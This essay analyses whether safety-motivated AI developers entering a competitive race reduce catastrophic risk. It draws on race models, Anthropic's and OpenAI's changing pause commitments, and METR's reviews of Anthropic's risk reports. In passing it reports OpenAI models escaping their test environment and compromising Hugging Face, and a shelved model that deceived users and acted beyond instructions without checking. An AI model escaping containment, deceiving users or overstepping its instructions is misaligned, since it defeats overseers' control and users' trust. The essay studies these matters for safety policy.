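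But Stafford and colleagues found that safer technology can tempt a rival to go ahead when it would otherwise have waited. In one of their examples, with an enmity of 0.3, the laggard can hold back if its attempt would carry a risk of disaster above about 17%. If the leader shared a method that reduced this risk from 18% to 16%, the laggard would go ahead, and the overall risk would rise. The follower in Gan's model already races at full speed, so it can't respond this way. Sharing is therefore safer with rivals who would go ahead anyway than with rivals who are waiting because they fear a disaster.

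### Anthropic's six-week delay

In November 2026, Anthropic decided to delay pretraining its next model, a real case of a developer near the front giving up time for safety. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and better protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

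The delay meets some of the conditions for a useful lead. Anthropic planned to spend the time on safety, and better security would make the lead harder to steal. RogerDearnaley, a commenter on the post, pointed out that the company was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety work.

Yet Lifland expects Anthropic's delay to postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, about 6% of the delay's length. This is the median from the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, and Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The estimate is low mainly because Anthropic delayed one training run "while not stopping R&D". Its researchers could keep improving their methods, with help from the models they already had, and use those methods when the run began. They could also make progress without a new pretraining run. *Analysis of limiting pre-training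 perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) mentions such progress as a weakness of limits on pretraining in general.

The same model gives larger delays for a measure that affects research directly. Anthropic also committed, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that this wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days, and a 60-day wait by 126 days. The 14-day wait causes a larger delay than the longer pretraining delay because it applies to every new model, so each slightly later model also delays the next. Gould and Bostock explain that the effect is still limited because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly less capable than the new one.

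Lifland's estimate doesn't measure the value of the safety work itself. If six more weeks of preparation make the next model better aligned and harder to steal, the delay helps even if dangerous capabilities arrive almost as soon as they would have without it. Anthropic may also have lost little of its research lead, for the same reason that the delay barely postponed the danger, although it could still lose customers by releasing later.

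Everyone else gains much less time. In Gan's full-speed race, where an extra month lowers the risk by about two percentage points, two to three days would lower it by less than a quarter of a point. To postpone dangerous capabilities by close to six weeks, Anthropic would probably have had to pause its capabilities research as well. With a three-month lead over a rival that had as much compute, it could do that once, but would lose the lead if it paused that way again.

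## Whether a careful entrant stays careful as the race tightens

The case for careful entry assumes that the entrant will be as cautious when the decisive system is within reach as it was at its founding. That may be years later, and its rivals may have caught up by then. Most race models can't represent a change in caution, because each player chooses its level of safety only once. Two recent models let players decide as the race unfolds, one about when to deploy a system and the other about how fast to develop it. In both, a developer can end up acting recklessly even though its preferences never change.

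### Why both players may deploy at a loss

In Tan's model, the first of two players to deploy artificial general intelligence takes the whole prize. Let V be the value of the prize, I the cost of deploying, s the probability that the system is safe and D each player's loss in a catastrophe. Once one player deploys, the expected payoffs are

leader: sV − (1 − s)D − I

follower: −(1 − s)D

The follower suffers the same catastrophe even though it has deployed nothing. So when a player compares leading with following, the term (1 − s)D appears on both sides and cancels. Leading is better whenever sV is greater than I, however large D is.

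Suppose the system is 80% likely to be safe. The player that deploys it first loses 8 points by doing so and wins 20 if it is safe, but each player loses 100 if there is a catastrophe. A player that deploys first expects to lose 12 points overall, and one that lets its rival deploy expects to lose 20. Each would therefore rather go first, even though it expects to lose points by doing so. If each player lost 200 points in a catastrophe, the expected losses would be 32 and 40, and going first would still be better by 8.

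A player without a rival would deploy only if it expected a gain, which in this example requires a prize of at least 35. Players who fear being beaten deploy for any prize above 10. Tan calls the range in between the "suicide region". If the loss from a catastrophe doubles to 200, the region grows from 10–35 to 10–60. Nobody deploys sooner because of the larger loss, but more of the deployments that would happen anyway now carry an expected loss.

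Tan also assumes that systems become safer as players spend more time on safety research. The same formulas then give the level of safety at which a player would deploy for a prize of 20:

| Who decides | Catastrophe costs each player 100 | Catastrophe costs each player 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| A player that expects its rival to deploy | 40% | 40% |
| A player without a rival | 90% | 98.8% |
| A planner who counts both players' losses | 94.5% | 99.4% |

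Under Tan's formula for safety research, reaching 90% takes four and a half times as long as reaching 40%.

Tan gives both players the same loss from a catastrophe, but the cancellation would hold even if their losses differed, because each player compares two of its own payoffs. A careful entrant that puts its loss at 1,000 points would still deploy at 40%, as would an incumbent that puts its loss at 100. If the model is right, an entrant that fears a catastrophe ten times as much as its rivals will make the same deployment decision as they do.

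This result depends on several assumptions. A catastrophe must hurt a player equally whether it leads or follows. Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which a state that doesn't strike first can hope to survive, so it has more reason to wait the more destructive a war would be. The winner must also get nearly all of the prize. If the follower received a quarter of it, the players in the example would hold back until the prize was worth 20 instead of 10, and if the follower received half, neither would ever gain by going first. The two systems must also be equally dangerous. A player has a reason to wait if it thinks its rival's system is safer than its own, and a further reason to hurry if it thinks the rival's system is more dangerous.

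The follower's payoff also applies only if the rival deploys when the player waits. If both players in the example wait, neither loses anything, so a player that trusted its rival to wait would choose 0 over −12 and wait too. A larger catastrophe would then give it more reason to wait. Tan treats the rival's acceleration as given because the race is already under way, and notes that Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) reached a more hopeful conclusion by modelling the choice before a race begins. They found that mutual restraint can be stable when the expected cost of misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of moving first. A careful entrant's restraint may therefore depend more on what it expects its rivals to do than on how much it fears a catastrophe.

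### When two firms can slow down together

Fudenberg and Koh study these expectations in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, which models a race between two firms. Danger begins once the more advanced firm passes a steadily rising safety threshold, and a disaster ends both firms' profits. Each firm can change its speed at any time, from a full pause to a maximum faster than the threshold rises.

A firm's profit grows with its own capability at a rate α and shrinks with its rival's at a smaller rate β. If safety rises at a fraction g of top speed, racing adds 1 − g more capability per month than keeping pace with safety. In the simplest version, where the hazard is the same at every distance above the threshold, two comparisons decide what can happen:

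- If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), the extra growth that both firms get by racing together, neither will keep pace with safety for long.
- If the hazard is above (1 − g)α, the extra growth that a firm gets from its own racing, racing at all times is no longer an equilibrium.

Between these values, both racing and pacing are equilibria. The firms prefer pacing, but each will race if it expects the other to.

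As an illustration, suppose safety rises at half of top speed, and a month of full-speed progress raises a firm's own profit by 4% and lowers its rival's by 3%. The two cutoffs are then a hazard of 0.5% and 2% a month. With a discount rate of 2% a month, Fudenberg and Koh's formulas give these results:

| Hazard per month above the threshold | What can happen | Longest wait for safety that level firms accept | Longest delay in seeing a rival's progress that pacing survives |
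|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | Racing only | – | – |
| 0.6% | Racing or pacing | 6 months | 4 months |
| 1% | Racing or pacing | 23 months | 24 months |
| 1.5% | Racing or pacing | 34 months | 59 months |
| 3% | Pacing only | 45 months | No limit |

When two firms are level and expect each other to cooperate, they race until they reach the safety threshold, then advance only as fast as the threshold rises. If they are already above it, they pause to let safety catch up, but only if the wait is short enough. In the third row, they pause if safety would take less than 23 months to catch up and race indefinitely if it would take longer. A long pause gives up too much growth, and the systems already in use remain hazardous during it.

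This is a problem for a developer that plans to keep up with its rivals now and slow down when the danger becomes serious. By then, capability may be so far ahead of safety that neither firm is willing to wait. The firms' preferences are the same on both sides of the 23-month limit.

#### What a leader gives up

A firm that is ahead can race indefinitely, or it can stop and let its rival catch up, after which both advance no faster than safety does. If the hazard rises with distance, the leader may also race a little further before it stops. Its choice depends on what it expects the rival to do after catching up.

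In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader at the safety threshold faces a rival that will never slow down. If the leader keeps pace with safety until the rival draws level, then races again, it earns about 1.5% less than if it had raced throughout. If both firms cooperated from a level start, each would earn 16% more than if both raced. A leader that cared even modestly about the public's losses might accept the 1.5% loss. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing becomes easier to sustain if firms count some of the social losses as their own.

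But this helps only if the careful firm is ahead. If it is level with or behind a rival that keeps racing, the rival's speed determines the hazard. The careful firm's own speed then affects only its profit, so it races too, which is another form of Tan's cancellation.

#### Why hidden progress makes pausing harder

Companies use new models internally before they release them, so rivals learn about progress late. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a fixed delay between development and deployment. A firm that secretly speeds up can build a lead during the delay, and it keeps that lead even if its rival starts racing once it finds out. A longer delay allows a larger lead, which makes speeding up more tempting. In the illustration, with a hazard of 0.6% a month, pacing collapses if the delay is longer than about four months.

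Firms could shorten the delay by revealing internal progress, for example to an outside evaluator such as METR that works inside the company. The model probably understates the need for such disclosure, because it assumes that systems pose no danger before deployment. In July 2026, OpenAI said its models had escaped their test environment and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

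### Pressures inside the company

Both models treat a developer as a single decision-maker with fixed aims, but a real company's aims can shift as it takes on investors, customers and staff.

Investors who expect a return may object to delays that the founders would have accepted. *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) reports that 12 former OpenAI employees argued in an April 2025 court brief that the company's planned restructuring would encourage it to cut more corners on safety. This was a prediction, but it was informed by their experience working there.

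Precautions also use compute that could serve customers. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring its models takes roughly 20% as much compute as running them. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that a few weeks after publishing that estimate, the company stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan because it was short of capacity. If a developer funds its next model with revenue from the current one, using scarce compute for precautions reduces both its current revenue and its budget for the next model.

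Staff turnover can make a company less cautious even if nobody changes their mind. If 30 of 100 employees would vote to delay a risky launch and half of them resign in protest, the share in favour of delay falls from 30% to about 18%. OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling future AI systems, in May 2024 after both of its leaders resigned. But departures can also make a company more cautious. Siddiqui links OpenAI's more cautious tone in September 2026 partly to resignations and to public warnings from former researchers.

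### What Anthropic promised about pausing alone

Successive versions of Anthropic's scaling policy show what one careful entrant was willing to promise at different times. The original, from September 2023, required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. An October 2024 revision kept the commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

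In May 2025, Anthropic put its stricter ASL-3 safeguards into effect for the first time. That same month, it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the models' capabilities didn't warrant protection against such people. That judgment may well have been correct, but a company that sets its own standard can always adjust it when it has to meet it.

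Anthropic dropped the requirement to pause alone in version 3.0 of its policy (February 2026). It now argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic made the change in advance, saying that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons in the announcement: the company often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and a single company might be unable to achieve the strictest safeguards. Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider, quoted in Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*.

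The current policy still commits Anthropic to delay in two situations. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, it will at least match them. In other cases, Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing.

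These commitments closely resemble the cooperative equilibrium in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where a leader pauses until its rival catches up and firms that are level pause together. The revision therefore doesn't prove that Anthropic cares less about catastrophe than it did in 2023, because a firm whose preferences hadn't changed could have made the same revision on realising that it might be level with a reckless rival. But the case for careful entry assumes that the other developers are reckless, and Anthropic no longer promises to pause in that situation.

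Some outsiders had relied on the earlier promise. A commenter in the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast, as Ulysses had his crew tie him so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that when the policy changed, a board member used the same image to explain what the company wanted to avoid.

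OpenAI had reserved a similar freedom in April 2025, saying it might adjust its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, as Digital Watch's *OpenAI updates safety rules amid AI race* reports. It also promised to confirm first that the risks had changed and to acknowledge any adjustment publicly. With clauses like these, one careless developer could lead the others to relax their standards even though each would have preferred to keep them.

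### When OpenAI held back

OpenAI was founded partly as a careful alternative to Google, and its conduct in 2026 is evidence that caution can survive a tight race. After the July escape, it stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. It said the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays" to its research. But the slowdown was short. OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28, according to its *Path to Astra*, and released GPT-6 Astra, its most capable public model at the time, on September 3.

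Tan predicts that "warning shots", or disasters short of a catastrophe, won't do much to slow a race, because they only raise players' estimates of a loss that cancels out of Tan's formula. But an accident can also show that systems are less safe than developers thought, and the formula does depend on how safe players think the systems are. If the players in the earlier example lowered their estimate of safety from 80% to 30%, going first would no longer be better than following, and they would wait.

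On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what users asked without checking with them. OpenAI gave up a valuable product, as *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the model was expected to be a major improvement, especially at working without human help.

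This is good evidence against the view that competition always overrides safety tests. It is weaker evidence about the decisive moment, because OpenAI gave up relatively little by holding back. GPT-6 Astra had been on the market for less than four weeks, so OpenAI still had a new model to sell. A model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions also harms the company that sells it, by driving away customers and damaging trust. Unlike a shared catastrophe, this harm falls mainly on the developer that deploys the model, so it doesn't cancel out. A harder test would be a model that customers loved and whose only fault was a small chance of disaster for everyone.

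Shelving a release also doesn't stop research. On the same day, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. That would apply caution earlier, during training, though OpenAI described full safety cases as an aspiration. Earlier that month, Altman had told staff that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals, the kind of restraint that is easiest to sustain in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

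### Promises made before entry

Founders who expect these pressures could try to bind their company before it enters the race. Tan suggests one method, in which a developer deposits money with an independent custodian and forfeits the money if it deploys a system without an independent safety certificate. By Tan's formula, players would wait as long as a planner would only if each deposited twice its own loss from a catastrophe, which no company could afford.

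The formula may be too pessimistic. It counts the deposit as lost only when the system turns out unsafe, but under the rule as Tan describes it, a developer loses the deposit for any uncertified deployment. In the example, going first was worth 8 points more than following, so a deposit slightly larger than 8 would remove the temptation to go first.

A rule like this works best when it binds everyone, but a founder can bind only one company. An equal split of the prize removes the temptation to go first only if both players promise it. If only the entrant promised the loser half the prize, the prize at which the players deploy would rise from 10 to 20, well below the 35 that a player without a rival would require.

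An entrant that could not deploy an unsafe system would give its rivals less to fear. In Tan's model, a single incumbent that could verify this would wait as if it had no rival. But it would have done the same if the entrant had stayed out, and two incumbents would still fear each other. In this model, a binding promise can remove the harm that entry does, but any benefit has to come from something else, such as the entrant's safety research.

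A promise to pause can also fail if it is unconditional. In the illustration of Fudenberg and Koh's model, a rival would race past a firm that always kept pace with safety unless the hazard was above 2% a month. At lower hazards, a firm can deter its rival from racing by pausing only while the rival pauses and racing if it defects. This threat works only if the firm is willing to join a dangerous race, which may be hard to accept for founders who entered because they feared one.

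By this reasoning, Anthropic's conditional commitments are better designed than its original promise, but their enforcement is weak. Anthropic itself judges whether it has a significant lead, and its board can change the policy after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, even if the trust objects. A stronger version would give an outside body a veto over changes and access to the evidence about the lead.

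The terms would also have to be clear enough to enforce. Anthropic found that its models passed most of the quick tests for dangerous biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but it still couldn't show that the risk was high. It supported a longer laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models exist by the time they finish. A strict rule written in 2023 would have depended on tests that couldn't show how high the risk was. Founders could more easily write enforceable promises about things that outsiders can check, such as whether evaluators have access to unreleased models or whether a deposit has been paid. They are also freer to make such promises before they raise money, since later investors would be buying into a company that was already bound.

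## When every developer believes itself the careful one

A company can keep every promise its founders made and still raise the total risk if they were wrong to think it would be more careful than its rivals. Founders have to compare their company with its rivals before it exists, and several groups may reach the same flattering conclusion about themselves at the same time.

### Three founders with the same plan

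In Armstrong and colleagues' no-information race, each of n teams chooses a safety level of μ/(en). With μ = 1.5 and enmity e = 1, two teams each choose 0.75, and the risk of disaster is 25%.

Suppose three groups of founders are considering joining the race. Each believes its own system would carry only a 10% risk, and each calculates what would happen if it joined and nobody else changed anything. Its extra caution would lower its chance of winning from a third to 24%, but the total risk would still fall from 25% to about 21%. So all three enter. In fact, they are no more careful than the incumbents. The race now has five similar teams that each choose a safety level of 0.3, and the risk is 70%.

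Each group did its sums correctly. But it assumed that the incumbents wouldn't react, that no other group would enter and that its opinion of its own caution was right. The same model gives the total risk when the incumbents do react:

| Who joins the two incumbents | If the founders' own risk really is 10% | If the founders are like the incumbents |
|---|---|---|
| One group | 33% | 50% |
| Three groups | 36% | 70% |

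The founders' mistake about themselves accounts for 34 of the 45 percentage points that their entry adds. Even if they had been right, their entry would have raised the risk because of how the incumbents reacted. This race is a hard case for careful entry, since even a single completely safe entrant would raise the risk to 31% if it were no more capable than the others.

### How mutual distrust brings deployment forward

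Distrust of rivals also affects what a developer does once it is in the race. Tan uses the name "benevolent preemption" for going first because one believes that a rival's system would be more dangerous. The loss from a catastrophe, which cancels out in the basic version of Tan's timing game, matters again if a player thinks the two systems differ in safety. If *s* is the probability that its own system is safe and *s_rival* the probability that its rival's is, going first is better than following by

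sV − I + D(s − s_rival)

where V is the prize, I the cost of deploying and D the player's loss in a catastrophe. Tan calls the last term the "saviour premium".

With a prize of 20, a cost of 8 and a loss of 100, players in the basic game deploy once their systems are 40% likely to be safe. If each player believes its rival's system is always 5 percentage points less likely to be safe than its own, the saviour premium is 5 and each player deploys at 15%. Under Tan's formula for safety research, reaching 15% takes about a third as long as reaching 40%. If the two systems are in fact identical, mutual distrust raises the chance of catastrophe at deployment from 60% to 85%.

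A greater fear of catastrophe makes this worse. If each player loses 1,000 points in a catastrophe, a supposed safety advantage of 0.8 percentage points is worth 8 points, enough to offset everything a player loses by deploying. Each player would then go first no matter how unsafe its own system was. A careful entrant fears a catastrophe more than the incumbents do, so the same belief about rivals gives it a stronger reason to hurry.

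The saviour premium is sometimes justified, because if one system really is safer, everybody is better off when its owner wins. But two players can't both have the safer system, and the formula lowers the safety threshold just as much for the one who is wrong. Conversely, if each player in the example thought its rival's system was 5 points *safer*, both would wait until their own were 65% likely to be safe.

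A promise in OpenAI's 2018 charter fits this more hopeful case. If a safety-conscious project that shares OpenAI's values comes close to building AGI first, the company says it will stop competing and help. The promise depends on OpenAI recognising a rival as careful, which players in Tan's distrustful race fail to do.

### Why mistaken founders are the likeliest to enter

Tan connects the saviour premium with the unilateralist's curse, an argument about what happens when any member of a group can act alone. As Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, explain it, each member wants to act only if the action would serve the common good, but each estimates its value with some error. If the action is harmful, one sufficiently optimistic member is enough to bring it about. When N members each have a probability p of wrongly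 thinking that the action would help, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one acts is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If founding another AI developer would be harmful and five groups each have an independent 20% chance of misjudging this, the chance that at least one enters is 67%. With ten groups it is 89%. This can happen even if nobody is selfish or biased. The groups' average opinion may be quite accurate, but whether anyone enters depends on the group with the most favorable view of entry.

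The curse is usually about a single act, such as publishing a dangerous discovery, where a second person who repeats it adds little harm. But AI developers can enter a race one after another, and in many race models each entrant adds risk. In the example with five groups, there is a 26% chance that two or more enter.

The groups' errors are also unlikely to be independent, since the people who could found a frontier developer read the same papers and have often worked together. If all five groups always erred together, harmful entry would happen only 20% of the time, but all five would enter each time.

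#### How much to discount an optimistic estimate

Bostrom and colleagues compare the problem to an auction in which the winner tends to be whoever most overestimated the item's value. To guard against this, sensible bidders estimate what the item is worth assuming theirs is the highest bid. Someone who could act alone should likewise estimate what the action is worth assuming everyone else has considered it and decided against it.

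Bostrom and colleagues calculate this correction for a case in which the true values of possible actions average zero and people's errors in estimating them vary as much as the values themselves. A person deciding alone should act on any positive estimate. If two people could act, each should do so only when their estimate is at least 0.54 standard deviations above zero. With four people, the threshold is 1 standard deviation. People can apply the correction without talking to each other, but they need to know roughly how many others are in the same position.

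"The Unilateralist's Curse" also suggests ways to decide as a group. The people able to act could hold a vote, or each could imagine one and act only if a majority would approve. But a vote limited to those people can leave out sceptics who decided long ago that the action was wrong and so never acquired the means to carry it out. The problem is obvious in AI, where a researcher who thought another developer would do harm, and so never raised the money to start one, doesn't appear on any list of potential founders.

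Joseph Rotblat's history shows that people can make this kind of mistake sincerely. Rotblat, a Polish physicist, realised in 1939 that uranium could produce an explosive chain reaction and at first resolved to tell nobody. When war broke out, he changed his mind because he thought a German bomb was likely, and he set off the British bomb project by confiding in colleagues. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that the German threat had been smaller than it seemed. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too early to say whether his original decision was wrong.

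#### Whether the curse applies to AI developers

Bostrom and colleagues assume that an action has the same value whoever carries it out. A careful founder would deny this, because the case for entry is that it matters who builds powerful AI. This objection is sound if the founder really is more careful than other developers. But if most founders who believe this about themselves are wrong, entry has about the same value whichever of them enters, and the unilateralist's curse applies.

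Another objection is that acting alone has often turned out well. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* cites Bostrom and colleagues' concession that history doesn't clearly support their advice. Dissidents and whistleblowers have done a lot of good against the wishes of most of their peers. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies discouraged independent action so strongly that encouraging it was useful.

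By that reasoning, the advice matters most where little else discourages people from acting. Frontier AI only partly fits that description. A new developer needs billions of dollars, which stops nearly everyone. But investors provide the money because they expect a profit, so their approval is very weak evidence of whether another developer would be good for the world.

#### Overestimates of one's own caution

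A related selection effect arises from how founders judge themselves. Suppose 100 groups could each start a developer. Twenty would run it with a risk of 10%, and the other 80 would run it with a risk of 25%, the same as the incumbents. Each group has an 80% chance of judging correctly which kind it is, and only those that consider themselves careful enter.

Of the 20 careful groups, 16 enter. So do 16 of the 80 ordinary groups, because a fifth of them mistake themselves for careful ones. Half the entrants are therefore wrong about their own caution, and the average risk across all entrants is 17.5% instead of the 10% they each expect. This happens even though most groups judge themselves correctly and careful groups are as likely to misjudge themselves as ordinary ones. The ordinary groups that judge themselves correctly stay out, so the mistaken ones make up a much larger share of the entrants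 than of the original 100 groups.

### An experiment on overconfident entry

Real people may be overconfident to begin with, which would strengthen the selection effect. Camerer and Lovallo (1999), in *Overconfidence and Excess Entry*, tested whether people enter a competition too readily when success depends on their own ability.

In each round, a group of students decided at the same time whether to enter a market with room for two, four, six or eight successful firms. When there was room for four, the four highest-ranked entrants shared $50, with more for the higher ranks, and every other entrant lost $10. Nine entrants would break even as a group, because the five losers would lose the same $50 that the four winners gained. Each additional entrant would cost the group another $10.

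The ranking was decided by chance in some rounds and by how well the players did in a quiz or a set of puzzles they would take afterwards in others. More people entered when the ranking depended on skill. The students also forecast how many others would enter, so Camerer and Lovallo could check whether they had underestimated the number of competitors. Entrants often expected the group as a whole to lose money but thought that they themselves would make some, so underestimating the competition wasn't the main reason they entered.

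The effect was much larger when Camerer and Lovallo had told people at recruitment that knowledge of sports or current affairs would help them earn money. Those who volunteered tended to think they were good at such questions, but they didn't sufficiently consider that everyone else in the room had volunteered for the same reason. Camerer and Lovallo called this "reference group neglect".

Somebody who leaves an AI company over safety and starts a new one could easily make the same mistake. The founder may well be more careful than the average employee in the industry, but the people who founded earlier safety-motivated developers were a selected group too, and each had a similar reason for thinking themselves unusual. To predict how careful the new company will be, the founder should look at how careful those earlier companies turned out to be.

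The experiment is only an analogy. Its players risked small sums to win money for themselves, whereas careful founders say they want to protect everyone. An AI developer's caution is also probably easier to overestimate than skill at a quiz, because nobody can yet score caution as clearly.

### Five developers and their predecessors

The founders of several leading AI developers have presented their companies as an answer to the dangers of AI or to the failings of existing developers.

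DeepMind came first, in 2010, when hardly any company was openly trying to build AGI, so its founders had no established rival to distrust. They still took the danger seriously. In a 2011 interview on the forum LessWrong, co-founder Shane Legg ranked AI as the greatest risk of the century. Google bought the company in 2014.

A year later, Altman argued to Musk that they should start OpenAI so that somebody other than Google would build powerful AI first. OpenAI's launch announcement that December described the need for a leading institution that could put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interests.

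Former OpenAI employees, including Amodei, founded Anthropic in 2021. Amodei told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024 that arguing with someone else's vision is unproductive and that it is better to leave with people you trust and carry out your own. Musk, who had helped found OpenAI, started xAI in 2023. According to Tan, Musk presented xAI's "maximum truth-seeking AI" as a correction to the supposed misalignment of OpenAI's and Google's systems.

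Ilya Sutskever, another of OpenAI's founders and a leader of its Superalignment team, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024. The launch statement promised a business model that would protect safety from short-term commercial pressure. It named no competitor but clearly implied a contrast with companies that had products to sell. Yet the company also planned to advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead.

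Anthropic, xAI and Safe Superintelligence each had a founder who had helped to lead OpenAI. Within six years of OpenAI's founding, some of the people who knew it best had left to build a competitor. Their departure is some evidence that OpenAI's founders had expected too much of it, though people also leave over money, power and personal disagreements.

The founders could all be right if each new developer was more careful than the last. But the same series of foundings would occur if every group of founders overestimated its own carefulness and underestimated that of its predecessors. Readers can't tell from the founding statements which explanation is correct, because a sincere founder would write much the same thing in either case.

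Such beliefs persist after the company is established. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a list of criticisms by Nathan Calvin, who works on AI policy. One item is Anthropic's comment, after the September 2026 White House accord, that "you can't do safety from second place". If every developer believed this, none could let another stay ahead, and the saviour premium would give each a reason to hurry.

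### Can outsiders tell who is more careful?

Defenders of careful entry can rightly reply that some developer must be the most careful, but being the most careful of five isn't enough to make entry worthwhile, as the race with μ = 1.5 shows. Mowshowitz makes a similar point about Anthropic, that a company can be the best of the alternatives and still fall short of what the situation requires. If five developers each believe they are the most careful, at least four are wrong, so the belief is weak evidence by itself and a founder needs some other reason to think it is true.

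Outside checks could supply one. In the example with 100 groups, suppose an independent evaluator also judges each group that wants to enter, with 80% accuracy, and only those that pass can enter. About 13 of the 16 careful groups that wanted to enter pass, compared with about 3 of the 16 mistaken ones. The entrants' average risk falls from 17.5% to 13%. But the evaluator's errors have to be independent of the groups' own. An evaluator who only reads what the founders have written about themselves may repeat their mistakes.

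#### What companies give up

Outsiders can judge how careful a developer is partly by what it sacrifices for safety. In an October 2026 reply to Calvin, Amodei listed actions that had lost Anthropic business, including supporting California's SB 53 law on frontier AI, maintaining strict safeguards against biological weapons and delaying the release of a powerful model called Mythos. These actions are better evidence than a mission statement, because a company that cared only about profit would have had less reason to take them.

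Calvin's evidence to the contrary included computing deals worth $500 billion, the heavy use of Claude to speed up AI research, Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause alone, and a draft bill that would have overridden parts of state law. Amodei described the computing deals and research as ordinary business, defended dropping the promise as necessary flexibility, and accepted that the company could have handled the bill better. Amodei also argued that the costly actions far outweighed the criticisms.

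Both lists may be accurate, but there is no agreed way to weigh one against the other. Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic gave up a lot but thinks that in several cases other legitimate considerations left it little choice. A list of one developer's sacrifices is also weak evidence of relative caution without the same list for each competitor.

#### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR has examined Anthropic's assessment of itself more systematically. Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers models it had built by July. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary by a security blogger, notes that the company had raised its own rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" and had found a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in one of its safeguards against chemical and biological misuse. Anthropic was fairly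 open in publishing these findings, but the gap shows that a safety-minded company can overrate its own precautions for almost a year.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's view in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. They thought so mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or its success in giving the models good aims.

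This distinction matters a great deal to the case for entry. In a race model, the entrant's risk is the risk it would carry when it built the decisive system, and by then limited capability would no longer protect anyone. The part of Anthropic's conclusion that METR confirmed will stop holding as Anthropic's models improve. METR judged that the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence, and it wasn't sure that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there was one. Anthropic also acknowledges, as a limitation of the report, that relevant capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow.

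The review was also limited. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it but did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions during the publication process. The internal version contained examples that the public one left out, and these made METR think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

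METR had much more non-public data for a separate check in November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative about that speed-up, on the grounds that publishing it could help other developers go faster.

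The worry is reasonable, since rivals do learn from each other's work. It also means the race makes it harder to show who is careful. The public has to trust METR's summary, and competitors who might have been reassured by the evidence can't see it.

None of these reviews shows that Anthropic is safer than OpenAI or Google. To show that, an evaluator would have to apply the same tests to all three. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a first step, a pilot that examined the risk from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

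Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that people talk about "verifying" companies' safety claims as if the science were more advanced than it is. Companies don't state their claims in a standard form that an outsider could confirm or refute. They report results on alignment tests, but training may have taught the models only to do well on those tests. An evaluator can more easily check whether a company kept a specific promise than whether its next system will be safe.

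### A test for would-be founders

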